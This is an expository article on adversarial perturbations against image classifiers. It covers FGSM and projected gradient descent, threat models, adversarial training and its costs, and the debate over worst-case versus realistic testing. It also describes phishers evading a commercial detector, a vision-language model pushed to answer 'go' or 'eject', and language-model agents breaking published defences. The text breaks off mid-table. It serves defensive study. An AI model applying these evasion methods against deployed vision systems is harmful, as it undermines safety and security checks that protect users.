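# Adversarial perturbations in image classifiers and the testing of deployed vision systems

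## What an adversarial perturbation is

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input, chosen so that the model gives a wrong output while a person still sees the same thing. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories such as "stop sign" or "ostrich". Some perturbations alter every pixel by an amount too small to notice, and an attacker has to calculate them. Others, such as a logo pasted into a corner, are visible and need no calculation. Image models now help steer cars, verify identities and screen uploaded pictures, and somebody may gain from a wrong answer in each of these uses. Anyone testing such a system before release therefore has to decide which perturbations to try, which depends on how the different kinds work.

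### From pixels to class scores

A classifier receives a digital image as a list of numbers. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which software usually rescales to lie between 0 and 1. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. The classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It computes one score per category from the pixel values, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The category with the highest score becomes the label.

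That function is usually part of a larger product. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) describes how a self-driving car processes a traffic sign: a camera takes the picture, preprocessing turns it into an array of numbers, the model returns class probabilities, and the car brakes or drives on.

Engineers set the weights by training. They run labelled images through the model and measure its error on each with a function called the loss, which is large when the correct category gets a low probability. Then they adjust the weights to reduce the loss. To find which way to adjust each weight, they compute a gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight increases slightly. If the entry for a weight is 2, raising that weight by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02.

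The same calculation works on the image. With the weights fixed and the 150,528 pixel values as the adjustable numbers, the gradient gives the direction to move each value to increase the error. For an attacker who has the weights, computing this gradient takes about as much computation as one step of training.

### Goals, access and budget

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Take the goal first. Someone who only wants a car to miss a stop sign mounts an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do. Someone who wants the label "yield" in particular mounts a targeted attack, which is harder because a single wrong label counts. (Some of the security literature, including *Wild Patterns* (2017), calls the two "error-generic" and "error-specific".)

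An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, adds a "gray-box" range in between, which includes, for example, an attacker who knows the network's architecture but not its weights. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, rank what an attacker can learn about a model. They place weights above scores, because anyone with the weights can compute the scores, and scores above bare labels for the same reason. An attacker without the weights can still use a transfer attack or a query attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker holds, and then uses it on the target. In a query attack, the attacker improves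 a perturbation step by step by sending images to the target and reading its outputs.

What the attacker can do is usually a matter of size. Write x for the image, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation and f_k for the score of category k. An untargeted attack then succeeds when

argmax_k f_k(x + δ) ≠ y  and  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The first condition means that the highest-scoring category is no longer the correct one. For a targeted attack, this condition becomes argmax_k f_k(x + δ) = t, where t is the category the attacker has picked. In the second condition, ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value, and ε is the perturbation budget. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, use ε = 8/255, the most common choice for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. Each value can then change by up to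 about 3% of its range. Tests on larger photographs often use a smaller budget. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares four classifiers trained to resist attacks at 4/255. Other researchers limit the overall length of the perturbation (the L2 norm) or the number of values that change (L0).

None of these limits measures what people notice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the limit as a threat model and warns against reading it as a full account of visual similarity. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left exceeds an 8/255 limit along every sharp edge, though nobody would see the difference. Pasting a small emoji onto the photograph also exceeds the limit.

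### Counting successes

Testers report two percentages, which readers easily confuse. Let f(x) be the label the model gives to x, let δᵢ be the perturbation that the attack produced for test image i, and let # count images. The attack success rate is

ASR = #{i : f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(xᵢ + δᵢ) ≠ yᵢ} / #{i : f(xᵢ) = yᵢ},

the share of images handled correctly before the attack that the model gets wrong after it. Robust accuracy at budget ε, over N test images, is

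RA(ε) = #{i : f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} / N.

Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly and still labels 600 of those 800 correctly after the attack. The attack success rate is 200/800, or 25%, and the measured robust accuracy is 600/1,000, or 60%. A poor classifier can have low robust accuracy even if the attack rarely succeeds, so careful researchers also report accuracy on clean images.

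The condition "for every δ" is hard to test because there are too many perturbations to try. At 8/255, each value has up to 17 possible settings, so a single photograph allows up to 17 to the power of 150,528 combinations. Testers instead run a set of strong attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. A better attack might succeed on some of those images, so the measured figure is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, as Salvatore and colleagues point out. Their own measurements use AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. One ordinary CIFAR-10 network in their study labelled 94.78% of clean images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 0%.

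Definitions also vary from paper to paper. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, count every change of label as a success, including a change from one wrong category to another. Counting such changes can make the same attack look more damaging when the classifier is weak, though it makes little difference when the classifier is accurate.

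### The discovery, 2013–2014

The idea is older than the current generation of neural networks. NIST traces it to theoretical work from 1988 and to two 2004 papers, which showed that spammers could get past spam filters that used simple linear classifiers. In 2013, two groups independently turned the search for inputs that fool a classifier into an optimisation problem that a computer could solve for many kinds of model.

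In computer security, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) lowered a detector's "malicious" score by following its gradient, while keeping the altered input within a maximum distance of the original. They presented the paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, at a conference in 2013 and posted it online four years later. They first attacked a classifier of handwritten digits, which labelled an altered "3" as a "7" although it looked only slightly like a 7. They then attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, and one kind of linear classifier missed nearly every malicious file after five to ten additions to it. The 2013 paper also tested surrogate models, which are important in attacks on commercial services. The attack worked almost as well when they computed it on a surrogate trained on just 100 samples.

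The other group worked on image recognition and gave the phenomenon its name. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would produce a label l of their choice:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

They applied this to AlexNet, then a leading image network, and produced a row of assorted photographs that the network all labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 scale, or less than two steps on a 0-to-255 scale.

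Two other experiments in the same paper have influenced later research. In the first, Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial perturbations with random noise on handwritten digits. Perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of the networks they were made for to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as strong, made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%. In the second experiment, they trained networks on separate halves of the data and tested each network on adversarial examples made for the other. When they enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, examples made for one network caused an error rate of 43% in the other, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. They suspected that adversarial examples are rare but spread so densely through the space of possible images that almost every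 image has one nearby.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, disagreed with the picture of pockets and offered a much faster attack in support. Their fast gradient sign method needs one gradient calculation and sets

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the loss, θ the weights and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixel values. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1. Every value in the image therefore moves by the full budget ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

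Textbooks still reprint the method's demonstration on a photograph of a panda. With ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, the method changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image network from 2014. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.25, it produced error rates of 99.9% in a simple linear classifier and 89.4% in a neural network, which assigned an average probability of 97.6% to its wrong answers. Changes of this size are clearly visible, but the paper defends them because digits are essentially black and white, so people can read the altered ones without trouble.

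Goodfellow and colleagues also increased ε gradually along the direction of the gradient and found that the wrong labels persisted over a wide range. This result is hard to reconcile with pockets and fits better with a broad region that begins a short distance from each image. The method does not find the smallest perturbation, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method was designed for speed. Later attacks, such as projected gradient descent, take many small steps instead of one large one.

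### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, plus a constant, so a perturbation changes the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …. The gradient of the score is the list of weights.

Take an image with 150,528 values. Let each weight be plus or minus 0.001, and let each value move by 0.004, about one step out of 255. If every move follows the sign of its weight, every term in the sum is +0.000004, and the score rises by

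150,528 × 0.001 × 0.004 ≈ 0.60.

Moving every value the other way lowers it by as much.

Now flip a coin for each value instead. The terms are still 0.000004 in size, but about half are negative and they mostly cancel. The average shift is zero. To get the typical shift, square the sum: the products of different terms average out to zero, because their signs are independent, and what remains is 150,528 copies of 0.000004². The square root of that is

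√150,528 × 0.000004 ≈ 388 × 0.000004 ≈ 0.0016.

The shift in the score grows with the number of values n when the moves are aligned and with √n when they are random, so aligned moves shift it more by a factor of √n, here about 388. For random signs to shift the score by a typical 0.60, each value would have to move by about 1.55, which is more than the entire range of a pixel value, 1. In this sense, a camera's ordinary noise is almost harmless to the classifier, while a pattern of the same strength with the right signs can change the result.

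The same arithmetic explains why training on random noise failed as a defence in 2014. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their network on digits with random noise of size ε added to every pixel, and its error rate under the fast gradient sign method fell only from 89.4% to 86.2%. Training on images generated by the attack reduced it to 17.9%.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected one part of the original argument. With weights of a fixed size, the aligned shift grows in proportion to the number of values, so an image with four times as many pixels would be four times as exposed. But engineers start a network with smaller weights when it has more inputs, typically in proportion to 1/√n. The aligned shift then grows like √n, so four times the pixels means about twice the exposure. They proved this for a wide class of networks at the start of training and found in experiments that it largely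 persists afterwards, though stronger regularisation (a penalty on steep gradients) weakens the effect. The ratio between aligned and random moves is √n whether or not the weights are scaled this way.

That ratio holds well beyond the toy example. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that for linear classifiers, and for others whose boundary between categories curves only slightly, random noise has to be about √n times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label. Measurements on the deep networks of the time agreed. An earlier paper, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), found a factor of at least 15 in a linear case with 2,500 inputs. The 2016 paper also showed that an attacker who can optimise over only 1% of the possible directions, picked at random, needs a perturbation just ten times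 the minimum, which may still be too small to see.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how a network's output changes along a straight line through an image. An image and its fast-gradient-sign counterpart lay in different linear pieces of the function, and the line between them crossed more bends than a line in a random direction. This contradicts the strong version of the claim that networks are "too linear", in which the network acts as one linear function near each image. The explanation that many small terms add up still holds, because it needs only a gradient with many entries that an attacker can align the perturbation with, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that predictions from the gradient alone came close to the vulnerability they measured.

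Salvatore and colleagues have since proposed a geometric explanation. They estimate that the inputs an ordinary network confidently labels "cat" vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of a small image, whereas natural photographs of a given class vary in roughly 20. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy, but this correlation does not establish the cause. Salvatore and colleagues also judge that, after a decade of work, networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

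Newer architectures are also vulnerable. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* applies the 2013 method to PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The image showed a red traffic light, and the fixed question was whether to stop or go. After four steps of optimisation, "stop" still scored higher than "go", at 13.1 to 11.8. "Go" led by 13.3 to 9.1 after eight steps and by 13.7 to 5.6 after twenty. With a different target, the model answered "eject", which developers who had planned for only two answers would not have prepared for. The attack was white-box and the model was small, at 3 billion parameters, so results may differ for hosted products.

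### Computed perturbations and simple edits

The perturbations described so far are all computed perturbations, which an attacker calculates using the target model or a surrogate. Some are invisible noise spread over the whole image. Others are patches, visible patterns that stay within a confined area but can change that area by any amount. Patches suit an attacker who can put a sticker on an object or buy a banner on a web page but cannot change the rest of the picture. They can also be fragile. For example, NVIDIA reports that its basic version worked only with near pixel-perfect placement.

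The other family consists of simple edits, which are made without computing anything against a model. Someone adds an emoji, a logo or a word, or inverts the colours, and the model's answer changes. Such an edit usually exceeds any ε that a robustness benchmark would allow, but it meets the definition of an adversarial perturbation as long as a person still recognises what the picture shows. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot give an example that fails this condition, in which someone paints a yield symbol over a stop sign. The sign itself has then changed, so a model that labels it "yield" is right.

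A patch is as conspicuous as a logo, so visibility does not separate the families. Fenaux and Kerschbaum adopt an existing list of five situations that differ in how much freedom the attacker has. In the first, the perturbation must be unnoticeable, and in the second it only has to preserve the image's content. In the third, the input only has to look unsuspicious, in the fourth it only has to carry certain content, and in the fifth there is no constraint. Research began with the first two and has recently moved on to the third and fourth, where simple edits become a serious option for an attacker who does not care whether anyone notices.

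A tester with limited time has to choose among these, and specialists recommend three different approaches. One is to run the strongest attack anyone can devise, with full access to the weights, since a classifier that withstands it will also withstand weaker attackers with the same budget. Another is to copy what attackers actually do. NIST describes a case in which attackers cropped, masked and blurred images to get past a commercial phishing detector, with no optimisation. The third is to use perturbations of both families to check what the model has learned, because a label that flips when nothing relevant to a person has changed must depend on something else in the image.

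## The case for testing against the strongest possible attack

Accuracy on a test set measures how often a classifier is right on pictures that nobody chose to mislead it, so it doesn't show how the classifier will perform against an attacker who does. The ordinary network that Salvatore and colleagues measured, for example, was accurate on clean images but had zero robust accuracy. Security researchers conclude that a tester should search for the worst input as hard as the most capable attacker would.

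Carlini, Athalye and colleagues set out this view in most detail in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They give the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but an attacker can search for an input that causes one. They call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works.

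Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. Testers should therefore assume that the attacker has white-box access. A system that passes this test is also secure against attackers who know less, but the reverse does not hold. The defender may keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers for each input, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system.

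*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can also test altered images on a private account and publish only the one that works. Suppose a defence stops 95% of attempts and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The chance that at least one attempt in 20 gets through is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and for 50 attempts it is 92%. Real attempts are not independent, since a picture that resists one perturbation will probably resist similar ones, but the attacker can also try a different picture.

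Zhang and colleagues misled commercial vision-language models with a standard transfer attack, and they argue that visual robustness should be a "first-class security concern". They deliberately chose a basic attack, reasoning that if it works, the real threat must be worse. They only partly support the worst-case view, since they want researchers to move from standalone models to whole systems and think some systems could become safer even if the models inside them stay vulnerable.

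Carlini and colleagues concede that small pixel budgets don't match real threats well, and critics of testing against the strongest attack use this point against it. Defenders answer that a model that fails under a small budget will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, likewise treat robustness to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient, and consider even this "toy" problem largely unsolved. On this account, failing the test should count heavily against a model, but passing it rules out only one kind of attack.

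### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's and the defender's problems as a single formula. With J for the loss and θ for the weights, as before, it is

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible for one image x with correct label y. E is the average of these worst cases over all images. In the outer minimum, the defender looks for weights that keep this average low. Ordinary training has the same form without the maximum.

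A low enough maximum loss would guarantee that no attack within the budget can succeed on an image. The usual loss is J = −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct category. If the maximum loss over all allowed perturbations is below ln 2, about 0.69, then p is always above one half, and the model always chooses the correct category.

Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so the tester needs an attack that comes close to it.

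### Projected gradient descent

The attack that Mądry and colleagues chose was projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD. It begins at a random point within the budget, so each entry of δ₀ is a random number between −ε and ε. It then repeats the update

δₜ₊₁ = clip( δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x + δₜ, y)), −ε, ε ).

The attacker computes the gradient at the current altered image and moves every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. The clip function is the projection, which resets any entry of the perturbation beyond the budget to −ε or ε. A second clip keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. After a fixed number of steps, the attacker can restart from another random point. The image counts as broken if any run succeeds.

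An image of two pixels shows why each part is there. Let a and b be the changes to the two values, in steps out of 255, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. Suppose that the wrong category's score minus the correct category's score is

g(a, b) = 0.2a + 0.1b − 0.05ab − 3.

The label flips when g is above zero, and raising g is the same as raising the loss. On the clean image, g is −3. The gradient of g is (0.2 − 0.05b, 0.1 − 0.05a), which is (0.2, 0.1) at the clean image. Both entries are positive, so the fast gradient sign method jumps to (8, 8), where g is −3.8 and the classifier favors the correct label more strongly than before. The jump fails because the gradient changes direction along the way. Once a is above 2, raising b lowers g.

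PGD recomputes the gradient after every step. Two runs from different starting points go as follows.

| Step | Run 1: (a, b) | g | Run 2: (a, b) | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (−3, 5) | −2.35 | (3, 1) | −2.45 |
| 1 | (−5, 7) | −1.55 | (5, −1) | −1.85 |
| 2 | (−7, 8) | −0.80 | (7, −3) | −0.85 |
| 3 | (−8, 8) | −0.60 | (8, −5) | +0.10 |
| 4 | (−8, 8) | −0.60 | (8, −7) | +0.70 |
| 5 | (−8, 8) | −0.60 | (8, −8) | +1.00 |

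In run 1, the second step would have taken b to 9, and the projection cut it back to 8. The run then got stuck in a corner where every permitted move lowers g, and the label did not flip. Run 2 flipped the label at the third step. A tester who used only the fast gradient sign method, or stopped after run 1, would have recorded this image as robust.

Real networks seem easier to test than this example. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses lay close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses. Still, running PGD for more steps and from more starting points lowered the measured accuracy of their robust digit classifier, from 93.2% with 40 steps and one starting point to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starting points.

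### How a weak attack misleads the tester

A network's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports four results for one CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255. The network's accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. It was 86.0% when the perturbations were computed on a normally trained copy of the network and transferred. The weights were the same in all four tests, so the 40-point range comes entirely from the attacks.

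Modern attacks still differ in strength. In *ExGrad* (2026), a network trained on 100 ImageNet categories was 49.3% accurate under ten steps of PGD but 44.8% accurate under AutoAttack. The software used to run an attack can matter more than the choice of attack. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarised a comparison of 102 attacks on nine networks. They scored each attack by how close it came, over a range of budgets, to the best result that any of the attacks achieved. One version of a PGD-type attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the same attack from another software library scored 26%. They attributed such gaps to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. Arithmetic precision also matters. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that attacks using 32-bit numbers are significantly stronger than attacks using 16-bit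 ones.

An auditor who reads "robust accuracy 60%" needs to know which attack and implementation produced the number, and how many steps and restarts the attack used. Carlini and colleagues also require an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the defence being tested, because standard attacks with default settings can fail against a new defence for reasons that an informed attacker would get around. Many published defences have failed when other researchers retested them with adaptive attacks.

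### Adversarial training

The min-max objective also suggests a defence, adversarial training. Engineers run PGD on each batch of training images against the current weights, then adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. They repeat this throughout training, so the attack changes as the model does. The method is based on Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, which shows that following the gradient at the worst-case input is enough to reduce the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, but the worst-case loss fell steadily in their experiments.

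They also found that robustness requires larger networks. Very small networks trained against PGD learned to assign the same class to every image, although they could learn the task from clean images. The CIFAR-10 network with 45.8% robust accuracy was ten times wider than the standard design.

The attack used in training also has to be strong. The fast gradient sign method takes less computation than PGD, but networks trained on it can learn to resist only that attack. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) describe in *SORA* how this happens, often within a single epoch (one pass through the training data). Accuracy under the fast gradient sign method rises sharply, sometimes above accuracy on clean images, while accuracy under PGD drops to nearly 0%. The network has learned the right answer for perturbations of the exact size the training attack always produces, but a perturbation of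 a different size still fools it. Teymourian and colleagues prevent this by varying the attack's step size during training.

Scores have risen a good deal since 2017. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack. Its most robust CIFAR-10 model, from 2024, labels 93.6% of clean images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories, the most robust model labels 78.80% of clean images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 62.12% at 4/255. An attacker who can change each pixel value by less than 2% of its range can therefore still defeat the best ImageNet model on about one in five of the photographs it would otherwise label correctly.

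### The objection from cost

Critics reply that hardly any company will accept the accuracy loss that comes with this defence. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary models of the same architecture. The average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons across all the benchmarks used a similar architecture because no exact match existed. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points. The ImageNet matches were all exact, but Bunzel used ordinary models trained with an older recipe, so the true gap may be larger. A company that could choose any model would lose more accuracy, since the best ordinary ImageNet model in the comparison reached 91.0%.

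Adversarial training also requires more computing. Each attack step takes about as much computation as a normal training step, so training with ten attack steps takes roughly eleven times as long. Timings in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) confirm that the time per epoch grows linearly with the number of steps. *Generalist++* (2025) cut the attack from ten steps to three to save computing on ImageNet. Larger models also take longer to train. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, robust training of a smaller version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, took about 10 hours on one A100 processor. The larger version took about six days on four A100s, or about 576 processor-hours.

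How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistake does. On ImageNet, robust training lowers accuracy on clean images by an average of 8.5 points and gives an average robust accuracy of 46.7%. If the ordinary model fails on every attacked image and all errors are equally bad, robust training reduces the total number of errors only when more than 8.5 / (8.5 + 46.7), or about 15%, of inputs are attacks. Few products face that many. If an error under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. An identity check might well be attacked that often, but a tool that sorts holiday photographs would not.

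Making a model robust also now sacrifices less accuracy on clean images and takes less computation. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studies models that identify where a photograph was taken by matching it to one in a database. On two such models, its method raised the share of correct top matches under attack from zero to 47.3% and 55.3%, while losing less than 5 points on clean images. Plain adversarial training achieved higher shares under attack but lost 14.3 and 13.0 points on clean images. Developers can also start from a finished model. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) made a vision-language model with a 20-billion-parameter language component more robust on a single machine with four H100 processors, using only two attack steps per update.

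The objection applies to robust training, not to testing. Running PGD on a few thousand images requires no retraining and does not reduce the model's accuracy. A company that decides against robust training still needs the result to know what risk it is accepting.

### The objection that no attacker is that skilled

A product may have no attacker who is able or willing to compute gradients. Carlini and colleagues admit in a footnote that real adversaries may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars, a common example in research.

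Attacks require only modest skill, though, and less than they used to. Zhang and colleagues needed only public models and techniques about ten years old. Where a product has a defence, AI systems can do part of the expert's work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the paper and code for each of 51 published defences and asked for a program that would defeat it. In March 2025, the best agent succeeded on 21%. In the later conference version, several agents together broke 37%. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30%, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what an unskilled attacker can now do with AI help.

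Carlini and colleagues give another reason for worst-case testing, which holds even if no attacker exists. If a determined adversary cannot make the model fail with perturbations up to a given size, no accidental perturbation within that limit will either. This argument applies only to models that pass the test. Random noise does far less harm than an adversarial perturbation of the same size, so a model can fail the test and still cope well with dust, blur or a poor camera. Where nobody gains from a wrong answer, a failed test is weak evidence about the errors users will encounter.

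## The case for testing what attackers actually do

Many people who try to get past an image classifier don't care whether the picture looks altered. A spammer needs the advertisement to stay readable, and a thief with a stolen phone needs the lock to open. Some researchers and security engineers therefore argue that testers should work out who would attack a product and what that attacker would submit, then test the model on those inputs. On this view, a company learns little from a low score under an 8/255 perturbation budget until someone can name an attacker who has to stay within that budget.

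### Which attackers have to hide the change

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for such an attacker. They listed the five situations that Fenaux and Kerschbaum later adopted, and they tried to find a real product or service for each.

| What the attacker's input must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody can tell it from a given original | None found |
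| It keeps the content of a given original | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| It looks genuine to a person | A disguise worn past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| It carries certain content | Spam, malware, banned pictures on a social network |
| No condition | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The people watching the illegal boxing match want the attacker to succeed, so they will put up with odd cropping or a wide border. In other cases, a less noticeable change would help the attacker because it is easier to deny and may take longer to discover. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can switch to a visible one or start from another picture, so a test restricted to invisible changes underestimates what that attacker can do.

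Gilmer and colleagues then examined the scenarios used in earlier papers to justify research on small perturbations, and asked whether an attacker with the stated aim would choose that method. A vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which works against every model, and cars have to handle missing signs anyway. An intruder who wants to pass as an employee has to get past the guard as well as the camera, so a good disguise would work better than patterned glasses that fool only the software. A forger might alter a cheque so that the machine reads a larger amount, but a bank teller who compares the image with the payment will reverse the payment.

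They also describe the "test set attack", in which someone submits unmodified pictures until the model gets one wrong. Robust training makes this easier, because it usually raises the error rate on clean images. The most robust ImageNet model on RobustBench mislabels 21.2% of clean photographs, so an attacker who submits random ones needs about 1/0.212, or 4.7, on average. Against the most accurate ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison, which mislabels 9%, the average is about 11.

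Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with this part of the argument in a separate passage of the paper. He wrote that, for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The fast gradient sign method reliably finds such errors in most undefended models, even though the images it produces are a tiny share of all possible images. Goodfellow proposed choosing a model according to how often attackers are likely to be present. In one comparison that the paper reprints, a robust model was the better choice only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs.

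A small experiment by Gilmer and colleagues supports the argument more directly. They tested the robust digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood every published attack within its pixel budget. When they left each digit and a two-pixel margin around it untouched but let the background change by any amount, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six attempts and without access to the weights. People could still read the digits in both cases, so the classifier was not robust to edits that anyone could make.

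### How phishers got past an image-based detector

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) presents evidence from working systems. Its main case is a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a known company's website to collect passwords. The detector combines several image classifiers that check features such as the logo and the login form, and it sends uncertain cases to human analysts. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain.

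Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of the screenshots, stopping when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The others were unlike the detector's training data, for instance because a company had a new logo. The 100 pages relied on simple edits, often several at once. Twenty-five pages changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo and 20 used cropping. Sixteen left out the name, 13 left out the logo and 12 used a different one. Less common tactics were stretched logos (11), duplicated forms or images (10), background patterns (8), disguised login words such as "Passwrd" (6) and masking (3).

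Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that these tactics are unlikely to have come from gradient calculations, and phishers have used some of them against text-recognition software for decades. They do not give a count of computed attacks because it is seldom possible to tell from a finished image how it was made, and they write that only the attacker could confirm it.

The sample is also biased toward clumsy attacks, because it contains only pages on which the detector was unsure. A computed perturbation can produce a confident wrong answer, and analysts would never have seen a phishing page that the detector confidently passed as harmless. The sample is therefore good evidence that simple edits are common among the uncertain cases, but weak evidence about the pages that got through unnoticed.

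The other two cases concern the resources an attack takes. At Facebook, a spammer's picture has to pass four layers of checks. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth examines the content, with the kind of image model that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer typically cannot tell which layer blocked the picture. The first layer also stops anyone from sending a long series of slightly different images in a short time, which many query-based attacks require.

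The remaining case is a 2021 contest in which teams rewrote the code of ten phishing pages, without changing how the pages looked, to get past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded on every page and every detector. The winners, two scientists from the security firm Kaspersky, used 320 queries but made their last submission on day 42. One person working alone finished on day 12 with 608 queries. The fourth team sent 9,982, probably through automation that took little human effort. Researchers often count queries to measure how much effort an attack takes, which would make the winning entry the least demanding despite the work and expertise behind it.

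Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in a 2022 online discussion that the paper reproduces. Berlin thought that the optimisation would take criminals little effort, and that the harder part is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without a recognisable signature. Battista Biggio, who helped introduce evasion attacks in 2013, agreed that pixel limits are not much use in this setting, but thought that an automated search over realistic changes could still find blind spots. Such a search would let testers copy attackers' methods without waiting for attackers to think of each variation.

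Some researchers already test this way. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) draws on 451,000 real phishing sites, examines how attackers alter logos and other visible elements, and then tests detectors on systematically modified logos.

### How many queries real systems allow

A query attack works only if the product answers enough queries. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 271 people who build AI systems about what outsiders could do with those systems. Of the participants, 4.1% reported a system open to white-box evasion and 34.6% reported one open to black-box evasion. They worked on all kinds of AI, so these figures aren't specific to vision products. White-box access may be easier to get than the 4.1% figure suggests.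 Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study of phone apps, which found that 41% of the apps that used machine learning did nothing to protect their models.

Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that these systems allow with the number that 11 published query attacks need.

| Number of queries | Systems that allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
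| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
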